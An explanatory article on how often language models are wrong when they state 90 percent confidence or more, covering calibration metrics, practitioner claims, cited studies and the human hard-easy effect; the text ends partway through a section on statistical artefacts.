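# How often AI models are wrong when they say they are 90 percent sure

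## What the rule of thumb claims and how to test it

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state how likely its answer is to be right if the prompt asks for it, as in "Canberra, 95 percent". If that number were trustworthy, it would show users who can't check every answer which ones need checking. Models often put the number at 90 or above, and people who use them have learned to discount it. Their rule of thumb is that 20 to 30 percent of answers given with at least 90 percent confidence are wrong. The wording varies; for example, the practitioner amaljithkuttamath, in *When an LLM Says 90%, Should You Believe It?*, describes a hypothetical model that writes 90 percent and is right 70 percent of the time, which is a 30 percent error rate, the upper end of the range.

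The probability that a model writes out is its stated confidence (researchers also call it verbalised confidence). All answers with a stated confidence of 90 percent or more make up the high-confidence band, and the quantity that the rule predicts is the high-confidence error rate:

$$E_{90} = \frac{\text{wrong answers with stated confidence} \ge 90\%}{\text{all answers with stated confidence} \ge 90\%}$$

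Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some errors when its stated confidence is between 90 and 100 percent. If its confidence in that range averages 94 percent, it should be wrong 6 percent of the time, and its expected error rate can't exceed 10 percent for any mix of confidences in the range. The rule of thumb therefore puts the error rate at roughly three to five times what a 94 percent average implies.

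### A rate for a group of answers

The rule describes the answers in the band as a group and gives no way of telling which ones are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make the same point about calibration in general in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. A model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, although nobody knows in advance which answers are right. The error rate in a small group can also differ widely from the true rate. If the true rate is 25 percent and errors are independent, a batch of 20 high-confidence answers contains five wrong ones on average, but about 96 percent of such batches contain between two and nine, so counting two errors in 20 does not refute the rule.

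The denominator matters just as much, because published figures with very similar names use different ones. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law in early 2026 and reported a "High-Confidence Error Rate" of 31.7 percent for Meta AI, 15.0 percent for Perplexity and 6.7 percent for ChatGPT running GPT-5.2. The study counted wrong verdicts with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10, as the rule of thumb requires, but divided by all 60 cases. Dividing by only the high-confidence verdicts would give the same or higher rates. A third ratio divides by the number of wrong answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six laboratories, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72 percent) carried a confidence of 80 or more. Because this ratio leaves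 out the right answers, it cannot show how often high-confidence answers are wrong.

Anyone testing the rule must also decide which answers are right, and grading mistakes can easily look like overconfidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Automatic matching against the reference answers gave accuracies of 86 and 88 percent. The researchers then checked every supposed error by hand and found that the matching had rejected answers such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". After they corrected these errors and dropped one disputed question, the accuracies rose to 90.9 and 91.9 percent. If five of every hundred answers in the band are wrong and the grader wrongly fails five more, the measured error rate doubles.

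### Stated confidence, token probability and tone

Stated confidence is one of at least three signals that go by the name of confidence. The second lies inside the model. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer $y$ to a question $x$ gives the probability of the whole answer:

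$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer. The product becomes tiny for long answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, instead.

This number measures how likely the model is to produce that particular string of text. It can be low for a correct answer that has many equally good phrasings, and it changes with the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested this on five open models and four question sets. They kept every answer and every stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring token probabilities. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. A 90 percent cutoff would therefore select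 different answers depending on the preceding text.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidences with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. They found that stated confidences were often multiples of 5 percent, while fewer than 1 percent of token probabilities were, and that the token probabilities tended to be higher. A stated number may still be just a readout of the token probabilities, or the model may separately evaluate how well the answer fits the question. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts these two accounts. The rule of thumb concerns only the stated number, so it doesn't depend on which account is correct.

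The third signal is tone, meaning the presence or absence of hedges, refusals and expressions of doubt. It is the only signal available to most people who read a chatbot's reply. A fluent reply with no "perhaps" may sound 95 percent sure, but without a number it falls outside the high-confidence band, and the rule makes no prediction about it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so a result for one signal does not carry over to another.

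### The measures

Every measure below needs two inputs for each of $N$ answers: the stated confidence $c_i$, between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration is the agreement between them. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

so that answers at 60 percent are right 60 percent of the time, and so on up the scale.

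A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and plots the accuracy in each bin against its mean confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. As *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) points out, the diagram shows where on the confidence scale the model is miscalibrated, which a single summary figure cannot. Under the rule of thumb, the rightmost point has a mean confidence of about 94 percent and an accuracy between 70 and 80 percent. The horizontal position should be the bin's mean confidence because using the midpoint, 95, would misstate the error for a model that nearly always writes 99.

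The overconfidence gap is average stated confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)$$

The gap, average stated confidence minus accuracy, is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. Its weakness is that opposite errors cancel, so if confidence is ten points too high on half the answers and ten points too low on the other half, the gap is zero.

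Expected calibration error (ECE), the figure that calibration papers report most often, removes that cancellation between bins by taking absolute values:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is their number, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Because ECE uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes that a non-zero ECE can come from a mixture of both.

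Errors can still cancel inside a bin. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives a minimal example in which scores of 0.35 and 0.65 share a bin, the correct value for both is 0.5, and the bin's error is zero. Errors can also be hidden in the high-confidence band. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) describes an image classifier whose calibration error between 0.9 and 1.0 was only 2.15 percent, because most of its scores lay above 0.98 and were accurate. Its scores between 0.90 and 0.96 were badly off, but the average hid this. The high-confidence error rate is also an average over the band, so it can hide the same problem. That is one reason to look separately at answers given as exactly 100 percent, which Michael and colleagues put in their own bin.

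The Brier score dispenses with bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. For a group of answers that all have confidence $c$ and are right with frequency $a$, the score is $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. The first term is a penalty for miscalibration. The second depends only on how uncertain the outcomes are, so changing $c$ does not affect it. A model therefore gets its best score by stating the true frequency, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of a model that guesses at random among four options and reports 25 percent confidence each time.

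Discrimination is a separate matter: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

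An AUROC of 0.5 means that a model's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them completely. Good calibration does not guarantee a high AUROC. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has an ECE of zero. Such a model still gives its user no help in deciding what to check. A high AUROC does not guarantee good calibration either, since adding the same amount to every confidence can ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score for this reason.

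### Two systems with the same ECE

A small example shows why the rule's error rate can't be determined from ECE, the figure published most often.

System A gives 1,000 answers. Of these, 600 are in the high-confidence band, with a mean confidence of 94 percent, and 75 percent of them are right. The other 400 have a confidence of 70 percent, and 65 percent of them are right. With one bin for each group,

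$$\text{ECE}_A = 0.6 \times |0.75 - 0.94| + 0.4 \times |0.65 - 0.70| = 0.114 + 0.020 = 0.134$$

In the band 150 answers of 600 are wrong, an error rate of 25 percent, right in the middle of the rule's range.

System B states exactly the same confidences. In its band 92 percent of answers are right, and outside it only 39.5 percent are:

$$\text{ECE}_B = 0.6 \times |0.92 - 0.94| + 0.4 \times |0.395 - 0.70| = 0.012 + 0.122 = 0.134$$

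Here only 48 of the 600 are wrong, or 8 percent. The two systems match on more than ECE, as the table shows. (The Brier score and AUROC assume that every answer in the band has a confidence of exactly 94 percent.)

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 71% | 71% |
| Mean stated confidence | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Overconfidence gap | 13.4 points | 13.4 points |
| ECE | 0.134 | 0.134 |
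| Brier score | 0.226 | 0.177 |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| High-confidence error rate | 25% | 8% |

System A's miscalibration is in the band, where it does the most harm to a user who trusts high numbers, while System B's is almost entirely among answers it had already marked as doubtful. ECE combines errors from all confidence levels into a single number, so it can't show this difference.

With some extra information ECE does set a limit. Let $w$ be the share of answers in the band and $\bar{c}$ their mean confidence. Provided that no bin straddles the 90 percent line, the band's own contribution cannot exceed the total, so

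$$E_{90} \le (1 - \bar{c}) + \frac{\text{ECE}}{w}$$

For the two systems this gives $0.06 + 0.134/0.6$, or about 28 percent. An ECE of 0.134 is compatible with any high-confidence error rate from zero to 28 percent, so it can neither confirm nor refute the rule. The limit tightens as $w$ approaches 1, as it does in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. But for such a model the high-confidence error rate is nearly the same as the overall error rate on the task, so one hardly needs ECE to find it.

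The Brier score and AUROC do distinguish System A from System B, but they cannot be converted into an error rate for answers at or above 90 percent confidence either. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision models, which pick one of several given options and return a probability for each, on 1,273 medical exam questions in October 2026. Two of them, Kev 4B and Drex v1.5, had similar Brier scores (0.173 and 0.175) and AUROCs (0.784 and 0.777). Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, however, Kev 4B was wrong on 6 of 199 (3.0 percent) and Drex on 80 of 697 (11.5 percent). The models return these probabilities directly, so the figures do not test a rule about stated confidence, but the formulas are the same for both. The mean confidence in that band does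 not determine the error rate either. Two other models in the study, JEV and Solar Decide, averaged 0.982 and 0.979 there but had error rates of 1.7 and 10.8 percent. Freyer and colleagues calculated these rates by counting the answers at or above 0.90 and the wrong ones among them, and a test of the rule of thumb needs the same two counts for stated confidence.

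## What practitioners advise and where their figures come from

Posts and tutorials for people who build products on language models give at least three estimates of how often models are right when they express high confidence. According to the title of tianpan.co's *The Calibration Gap*, a model that claims to be 90 percent confident is right 60 percent of the time. GenAI Systems Lab's *Confidence Calibration*, a tutorial for engineers, puts the figure for leading models at 60 to 70 percent. The mildest estimate is that 20 to 30 percent of high-confidence answers are wrong. Among 100 such answers, a reader would expect 40 errors under the harshest estimate and perhaps only 20 under the mildest.

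None of these figures can be traced to a measurement. The 60 percent in *The Calibration Gap* comes from a hypothetical example with 1,000 predictions at 90 percent confidence, of which about 900 should be right but only 600 are. tianpan.co's post *LLM Confidence Calibration in Production* (2026) uses the same example and numbers. GenAI Systems Lab attributes its 60 to 70 percent to "studies" but names none, and the 70 percent in amaljithkuttamath's post is hypothetical. Neither the first statement of the 20 to 30 percent version nor an original study behind it has been found. It may have grown out of examples like these, in which writers pick a round number to make the gap noticeable. The rule could still be about right, but its popularity is weak evidence for it, since many of the posts may draw on one another or on the same few papers.

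### What to do with the number

tianpan.co's *Your Model's Confidence Score Is a Vibe, Not a Probability* (2026) is about software that acts without human approval. In its example, a customer support system issues a refund only if the model's confidence is at least 90 percent. The model invents a clause in the refund policy and gives its answer 95 percent, and the refund goes out. The post therefore advises against letting stated confidence trigger an action.

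GenAI Systems Lab recommends never showing customers the model's stated confidence as a sign of reliability. It suggests that a product that needs to communicate uncertainty check instead whether its documents support the claim, or whether the model gives the same answer when asked several times. *LLM Confidence Calibration in Production* calls stated confidence nearly useless to engineers unless they do further calibration work. The usual procedure is to send uncertain answers to a human reviewer and let confident ones pass. tianpan.co's *The Confidence-Accuracy Inversion* recommends reversing this in fields where an audit has found poor accuracy, so that the confident answers go to the reviewer.

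Some of this advice is inconsistent. *The Confidence-Accuracy Inversion* calls asking a model for its confidence "surprisingly useful", although it appeared on the same website as the post that calls the result nearly useless. GenAI Systems Lab treats stated confidence as meaningless but also suggests telling the model to qualify any claim it is less than 90 percent sure of. That instruction can work as intended only if the model has a usable estimate of its own reliability. The tutorial's opening example is also about tone and contains no percentages. In it, GPT-3.5 wrote "I am confident" about both Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, which it got right, and the date of the Battle of Hastings, which it got wrong.

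Others advise asking for the number but treating it with caution. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* tells everyday users that asking a chatbot how confident it is may be worthwhile on important questions, even though its judgement may be inaccurate. In the article's example, a drawing game, Google's Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 sketches on average and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) recommends that practitioners ask the model for several candidate answers with a probability for each, repeat the question several times, and combine the results.

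The disagreement is partly about what the number is for. A company that lets software issue refunds whenever the model is at least 90 percent confident needs calibration, because the cutoff determines how many bad refunds it pays. Someone with 20 answers and time to check five needs only discrimination, which means the doubtful answers get lower confidence than the rest. A model can do that even if all its confidences are far too high, so the number may be "useless" for issuing refunds but still help someone choose which answers to check.

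### The studies behind the quoted figures

To support its verdict, *LLM Confidence Calibration in Production* cites an average ECE "exceeding 0.377" as a consistent research finding about language models. The wording and the number match a sentence about GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna in the paper by Xiong and colleagues. The 0.377 is GPT-3.5's average over eight question sets, the lowest average of the three models. GPT-4 averaged 0.180 in the same comparison, so even in 2023 the quoted figure did not describe the best model tested. Further down, the post gives a range of 0.05 to 0.20 for most production models.

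The same post describes stated confidence as dramatically worse than the model's token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues also got better results from methods that use a model's internal information, but they considered the gap narrow. In their example, the AUROC was 0.605 with internal information and 0.522 without it, both close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

The post's training figures don't fully support its argument either. It attributes overconfidence to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce replies that people rate highly, and says this worsens calibration. But it lists an ECE of 0.135 for a model after reinforcement learning and 0.163 for the baseline without fine-tuning. By those figures, calibration improved slightly. Only the comparison with a third variant, which learned by imitating example answers and had an ECE of 0.034, fits the argument.

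*The Confidence-Accuracy Inversion* gives a range of ECE values "across major production models", from 0.108 to 0.726. The post links to *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026), which reports 24,000 trials on four models. The post's lower figure is slightly off, since the lowest ECE in the paper is 0.122, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The bigger problem is that most of the quoted range comes from one model. The upper figure is for Kimi K2, which got only 23.3 percent of the questions right, while the other three models had ECEs between 0.122 and 0.272.

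The post also states that when models give 99 percent confidence intervals on estimation tasks, the intervals contain the truth about 65 percent of the time. This matches the finding in *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), but the paper tested a different task from the one in the rule of thumb. Its questions ask for rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the reference answer is the nearest power of ten. The models had to give lower and upper bounds that would contain the answer with a set probability. The main models were small and inexpensive: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model.

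In that experiment the researchers set the confidence level and the model chose how wide to make the interval, whereas the rule of thumb is about a model that gives one answer and states its own confidence. The 35 percent of intervals that missed are therefore not a high-confidence error rate. Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty had almost no effect. Its intervals contained the answer 63 percent of the time when the target was 90 percent, 59 percent when it was 95 and 64 percent when it was 99. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model acts as if it considered only some of the values its knowledge allows and ignored the extremes. That would explain why a higher target made so little difference, but it isn't obvious how the explanation would apply to a question with a single answer, such as the capital of Australia.

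### From an average to an error rate

Several posts infer an error rate from an ECE. *The Confidence-Accuracy Inversion* states that an ECE of 0.4 means answers given at 90 percent confidence are right about 50 percent of the time. This is true if the model gives every answer 90 percent confidence and is overconfident. Otherwise the inferred error rate can be very wrong, as the comparison of Systems A and B showed.

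*LLM Confidence Calibration in Production* tells readers to expect 37 percentage points of systematic error, based on GPT-3.5's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.377. Even for GPT-3.5, that figure was a poor guide to individual tasks, because the model's ECE ranged from 0.224 to 0.660 across the eight question sets.

*The Calibration Gap* quotes an ECE of 0.45 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and misreads it as meaning that nearly half of the model's confidence scores are wrong by almost half. ECE is the average size of the error, not the share of answers affected. The post also gives GPT-4o's accuracy as 35 percent. If both figures are right, the model's average confidence was at most 80 percent, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE. The two figures don't show how often GPT-4o was right when it claimed to be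 90 percent sure.

One of the quoted figures counts against the rule of thumb. The tianpan.co post about refunds mentions a medical study in which the strongest model had a mean ECE of about 0.06. If at least half of that model's answers were in the high-confidence band, and those answers had a mean confidence of 94 percent, then by the limit from the previous section at most 18 percent of them were wrong.

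### The 102-question test

amaljithkuttamath's post does contain a measurement. It put 102 factual questions on geography, science, history, mathematics and common knowledge to one model, which it does not name, and required a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. Mean confidence was 89 percent, accuracy was 86 percent and the ECE was 0.107. Between 90 and 100 percent confidence, the model was right around 88 percent of the time. That is an error rate of about 12 percent, slightly more than a calibrated model could have and well short of 20 to 30 percent.

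The post doesn't give the number of answers in the band, but its other figures imply an upper limit. An accuracy of 86 percent on 102 questions means 14 wrong answers. Of the nine the post describes, seven had confidences between 45 and 72 percent, and two had what it calls moderate confidence. If those two were also below 90, the band contained at most five wrong answers and, at an error rate of 12 percent, at most about 42 answers in all. With five errors in 42, the 95 percent interval for the true error rate runs from about 5 to 25 percent, so the test can't rule out the lower half of the rule's range.

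Its conclusion that models are overconfident also needs qualification. Confidence exceeded accuracy by only 3 points on average, while the ECE was 10.7 points. Both figures can be right only if the model was underconfident in some bins, which by subtraction account for roughly 4 of the 10.7 points. The most memorable mistakes also came at lower confidence. The model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia at 72 percent and Lagos as the capital of Nigeria at 58 percent, apparently because it picked the best-known city. A user who checked every answer below 90 percent would have caught both.

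Stated confidence did better in another practitioner's test. Circo (2026), in *How Confident are AI Classifiers About Their Own Confidence?*, had OpenAI's gpt-5-nano read 500 short descriptions of injuries and pick the injured body part from a list of over 20 codes. The prompt included the official coding rules and some labelled examples. The model was right in 86 percent of cases overall and in 98 percent of the 239 cases where it stated a confidence above 0.9. Those 239 exclude answers at exactly 0.90, which belong in the high-confidence band, but including the whole next confidence bin down would raise the error rate only from 2 to about 5 percent.

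Token probabilities did worse on the same cases. They were above 0.9 for 434 of the 500 answers and averaged 0.99 across those 434, but only 92 percent of them were right. GenAI Systems Lab recommends token probabilities as the better signal, which would have been a mistake on this task. Like the test with the 102 questions, this was an informal test of one model on one kind of task, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for models in general.

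### How people read a confident answer

The advice to hide the number from users assumes that they would trust it too much. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments on a closely related question, led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and published as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The researchers gave 301 native English speakers in the United States 40 questions each, ranging from high school to professional level, together with a language model's answers.

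In the first experiment, participants saw the model's standard explanation for each answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They consistently overestimated this likelihood and could not tell from the explanations which answers were reliable. The explanations stated no level of confidence, so people can overestimate a model's accuracy even when it gives no number, and hiding the number solves only part of the problem.

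In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with a phrase such as "I am not sure the answer is A", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants trusted the answers most when the explanation began with "I am sure" and least when it began with "I am not sure". They also trusted answers with longer explanations more, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A chatbot that gives long explanations may therefore gain trust whatever its stated confidence.

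The researchers then asked whether people would judge answers better if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. UC Irvine reports that with matched wording, participants' estimates came closer to the true accuracy and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* explains that the researchers simulated the matching afterwards, although the university's account reads as if participants had used a system with matched wording. The researchers used two thresholds on the model's confidence score to assign each answer the low, medium or high wording. They then kept a participant's estimate only if that person had happened to see the assigned wording.

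This is a reasonable way to estimate the immediate effect of matched wording, but it can't show what people would do after weeks with such a system. They might learn that "I am sure" is informative, or they might stop checking the answers that come with it. The participants also read phrases rather than percentages, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about a display of "95 percent". And the gain depended on a confidence score that tracked accuracy. The second experiment suggests that users would believe a product that turned an inflated 95 percent into "I am sure".

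## When the arithmetic gives 20 to 30 percent error

The 20 to 30 percent figure doesn't come from any known measurement, but arithmetic shows which combinations of model and task would make it true. The calculation uses three quantities. Task accuracy, $a$, is the share of all answers that are right, whatever their stated confidence. $h_1$ is the share of right answers given with a stated confidence of 90 percent or more, and $h_0$ is the share of wrong answers given with that confidence.

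Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions with $a = 0.7$, $h_1 = 0.9$ and $h_0 = 0.7$. It gets 700 right and 300 wrong. Of the 700 right answers, 90 percent, or 630, fall in the high-confidence band. So do 70 percent of the 300 wrong answers, or 210. The band then contains 840 answers, and 210 of them are wrong, which is 25 percent. In general, right answers in the band make up $a h_1$ of all answers and wrong ones make up $(1-a)h_0$. The high-confidence error rate is the wrong ones divided by the sum of the two:

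$$E_{90} = \frac{(1-a)\,h_0}{a\,h_1 + (1-a)\,h_0}$$

Doctors use the same formula to work out what share of positive test results are false alarms. That share depends on how common the disease is as well as how accurate the test is.

The values 0.9 and 0.7 are invented. They describe a model that states 90 percent confidence or more on 90 percent of its right answers and 70 percent of its wrong ones. With these values fixed, the error rate among those confident answers is about 4 percent when the model's overall accuracy is 95 percent, 16 percent at 80, 25 percent at 70, 44 percent at 50 and 76 percent at 20. For this model, the rule of thumb of 20 to 30 percent error is right only on tasks where accuracy is between about 65 and 76 percent.

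Rewriting the formula in terms of odds makes it easier to see what matters:

$$\frac{E_{90}}{1-E_{90}} = \frac{1-a}{a} \times \frac{h_0}{h_1}$$

The odds that a high-confidence answer is wrong equal the odds that any answer is wrong, divided by $h_1/h_0$. This ratio is how many times as often right answers get 90 percent or more as wrong answers do. Only the ratio matters, so a model with shares of 0.45 and 0.35 would have the same error rate in the band as the one above, with half as many answers there.

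| Task accuracy | Error rate, ratio 1 | Ratio 1.29 (0.9 / 0.7) | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 12.5% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 25% | 9% |
| 20% | 80% | 76% | 57% | 29% |
| Accuracy range where the rule holds | 70–80% | 65–76% | 44–57% | 19–29% |

The ratio can vary a lot between cases. Systems A and B, the two invented systems with the same ECE, were both 71 percent accurate, but their ratios were 1.2 and 4.7, so A had an error rate of 25 percent and B had one of 8 percent. Accuracy was 86 percent in both practitioners' tests, but the ratios calculated from the published figures were about 1.2 for amaljithkuttamath's 102 questions and about 8 for Circo's injury descriptions.

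At an accuracy above 80 percent, the rule can be true only if the ratio is below 1, meaning the model gives confidence of 90 percent or more to wrong answers more often than to right ones. That could happen on a set full of trick questions, but it would be a strange default assumption. On hard tasks, the ratio has to be high for the band's error rate to match its confidence. An average confidence of 94 percent implies an error rate of 6 percent, which requires a ratio of about 7 at an accuracy of 70 percent, 16 at 50 percent and 63 at 20 percent.

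### When every answer gets 90 percent or more

If a model states at least 90 percent for everything, $h_1$ and $h_0$ are both 1 and the formula reduces to

$$E_{90} = 1 - a$$

The high-confidence error rate then equals the task's error rate. The user learns nothing from an answer being in the band, because every answer is. If 20 to 30 percent of such a model's high-confidence answers are wrong, it gets 70 to 80 percent of the questions right. The same holds whenever $h_1 = h_0$, even if only half of the answers are in the band. The exact confidence within the band may still be somewhat useful, since answers at 99 percent could be right more often than answers at 91 percent.

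Few models are quite so uniform, but the error rate is already nearly fixed when most answers are in the band. Let $w$ be the share of all answers that are in the band. The right answers in the band can't outnumber all the right answers, and the wrong ones in it can't outnumber all the wrong answers, so

$$1 - \frac{a}{w} \;\le\; E_{90} \;\le\; \frac{1-a}{w}$$

If a model is right 70 percent of the time and gives 95 percent of its answers a confidence of 90 percent or more, between 26 and 32 percent of those high-confidence answers must be wrong. At the same accuracy, the high-confidence error rate can't be below 20 percent if at least 87.5 percent of answers are in that band. This holds however well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because the band contains more answers than the model gets right.

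### Confidence that lags behind difficulty

In the example with a ratio of 1.29, the same model is underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. On a task where its accuracy is 95 percent, it is wrong on 4 percent of the answers in the band, less than the 6 percent that an average confidence of 94 percent implies. On a task where its accuracy is 70 percent, it is wrong on 25 percent of them. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect.

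It occurs when confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. Let $m_1$ be the average stated confidence of a model's right answers and $m_0$ that of its wrong answers. Then

$$\text{average confidence} = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0 = m_0 + a\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

If $m_1$ and $m_0$ stay the same from task to task, a fall of one point in accuracy lowers average confidence by only $m_1 - m_0$ points. For example, if a model's confidence averages 95 percent on right answers and 88 percent on wrong ones, a fall in accuracy from 95 to 50 percent lowers its average confidence only from 94.7 to 91.5 percent. The overconfidence gap grows from slightly below zero to 41.5 points, although the way the model states its confidence has not changed.

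Under these conditions, average confidence would change as much as accuracy only if the model gave 100 percent to every right answer and zero to every wrong one. A less perfect model can avoid the effect only by stating lower confidence on hard tasks, even for the answers it gets right, so it needs some estimate of how hard the task is. Subtracting ten points from every confidence score would change the accuracy at which average confidence is correct, but confidence would still respond just as weakly to difficulty.

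### The effect in people

Researchers described the effect in people long before anyone measured the confidence of language models. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, credit a 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff with drawing attention to it. People in that research were overconfident on hard sets of general-knowledge questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the switch came at sets where they answered 75 to 80 percent of the questions correctly.

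The 1977 paper classed questions as hard or easy by how many participants got them right. This exaggerates the effect, because a question that people miss through bad luck counts as hard and also makes them look overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, therefore set the difficulty in advance. They used 500 questions with two options each, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants, and classed as easy the 250 with the largest ratios between the two quantities being compared. Participants picked an answer and stated the probability that it was right, from 0.5 (a guess) to 1.0 (certainty).

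Accuracy was 81.4 percent on the easy questions and 57.8 percent on the hard ones, and the effect was still there. Even among the 12 untrained participants, who were overconfident as a group, ten were underconfident on the easy half. When participants stated 0.5 on an easy question, they were right about 60 percent of the time, so they knew more than they thought. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured each person's response to difficulty with a ratio:

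$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{mean confidence}_{\text{easy}} - \text{mean confidence}_{\text{hard}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{easy}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{hard}}}$$

A value of 1 means confidence changes as much as accuracy does, and 0 means it doesn't change at all. The untrained participants averaged 0.37. Fifteen people who had earlier been trained in calibration averaged 0.30, and eight experts on probability judgment, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, averaged 0.60. The highest individual score was 0.73. The untrained group's confidence would have matched its accuracy on a test where it got about 78 percent right. Someone with that balance point and a sensitivity of 0.37 would state an average confidence of about 84 percent where accuracy is 95 percent, and about 68 percent where accuracy is 50 percent.

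The experts knew the literature on overconfidence and seem to have overcorrected, since all eight were underconfident overall. The trained group had the best calibration score, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that it may have been lucky, because the test was about as hard as the questions it had trained on. They also doubt that people can easily become fully sensitive to difficulty. An easy question is just one whose answer feels certain, so a person would have to notice both how sure they feel and how hard the question is, then lower their confidence to account for the difficulty.

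When people give an answer a 0.90 probability of being correct, they are typically right only about 75 percent of the time, according to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980). That 25 percent error rate is in the middle of the range people now quote for language models, although there is no evidence that the newer rule came from the older finding. Answers that people called absolutely certain were wrong about 20 percent of the time, and the participants were willing to bet money on them. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* gives a range of 15 to 30 percent for the 1977 experiments behind that figure. In a survey by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), respondents who were 100 percent sure were wrong 15 percent of the time.

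Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained participants were also wrong on 15 percent of their certain answers. They called 22.4 percent of their answers certain and got 68.4 percent right overall, so by the odds formula they were about 2.6 times as likely to say they were certain when they were right as when they were wrong. The trained group and the experts said they were certain much less often. The trained group was wrong on 4 percent of those answers and the experts on 3 percent, which gives ratios of about 12 and 11. The groups differed much more in how well they used certainty than in how much they knew, since the trained group's overall accuracy was slightly below the untrained group's.

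These human rates also depend on how hard the questions are. Guessing between two options gives 50 percent accuracy, and accuracy on most of the tests that Juslin and colleagues reviewed was near 70 percent. A language model answering open questions can be right 20 percent of the time or less, so the human figure of 25 percent is no reason to expect the same figure for the model.

### Whether the effect is a statistical artefact

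One objection is that random error can produce the hard-easy effect, so the effect is not evidence about judgment. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed that noise in otherwise accurate judgments could explain why some studies found people underconfident and others found them overconfident.

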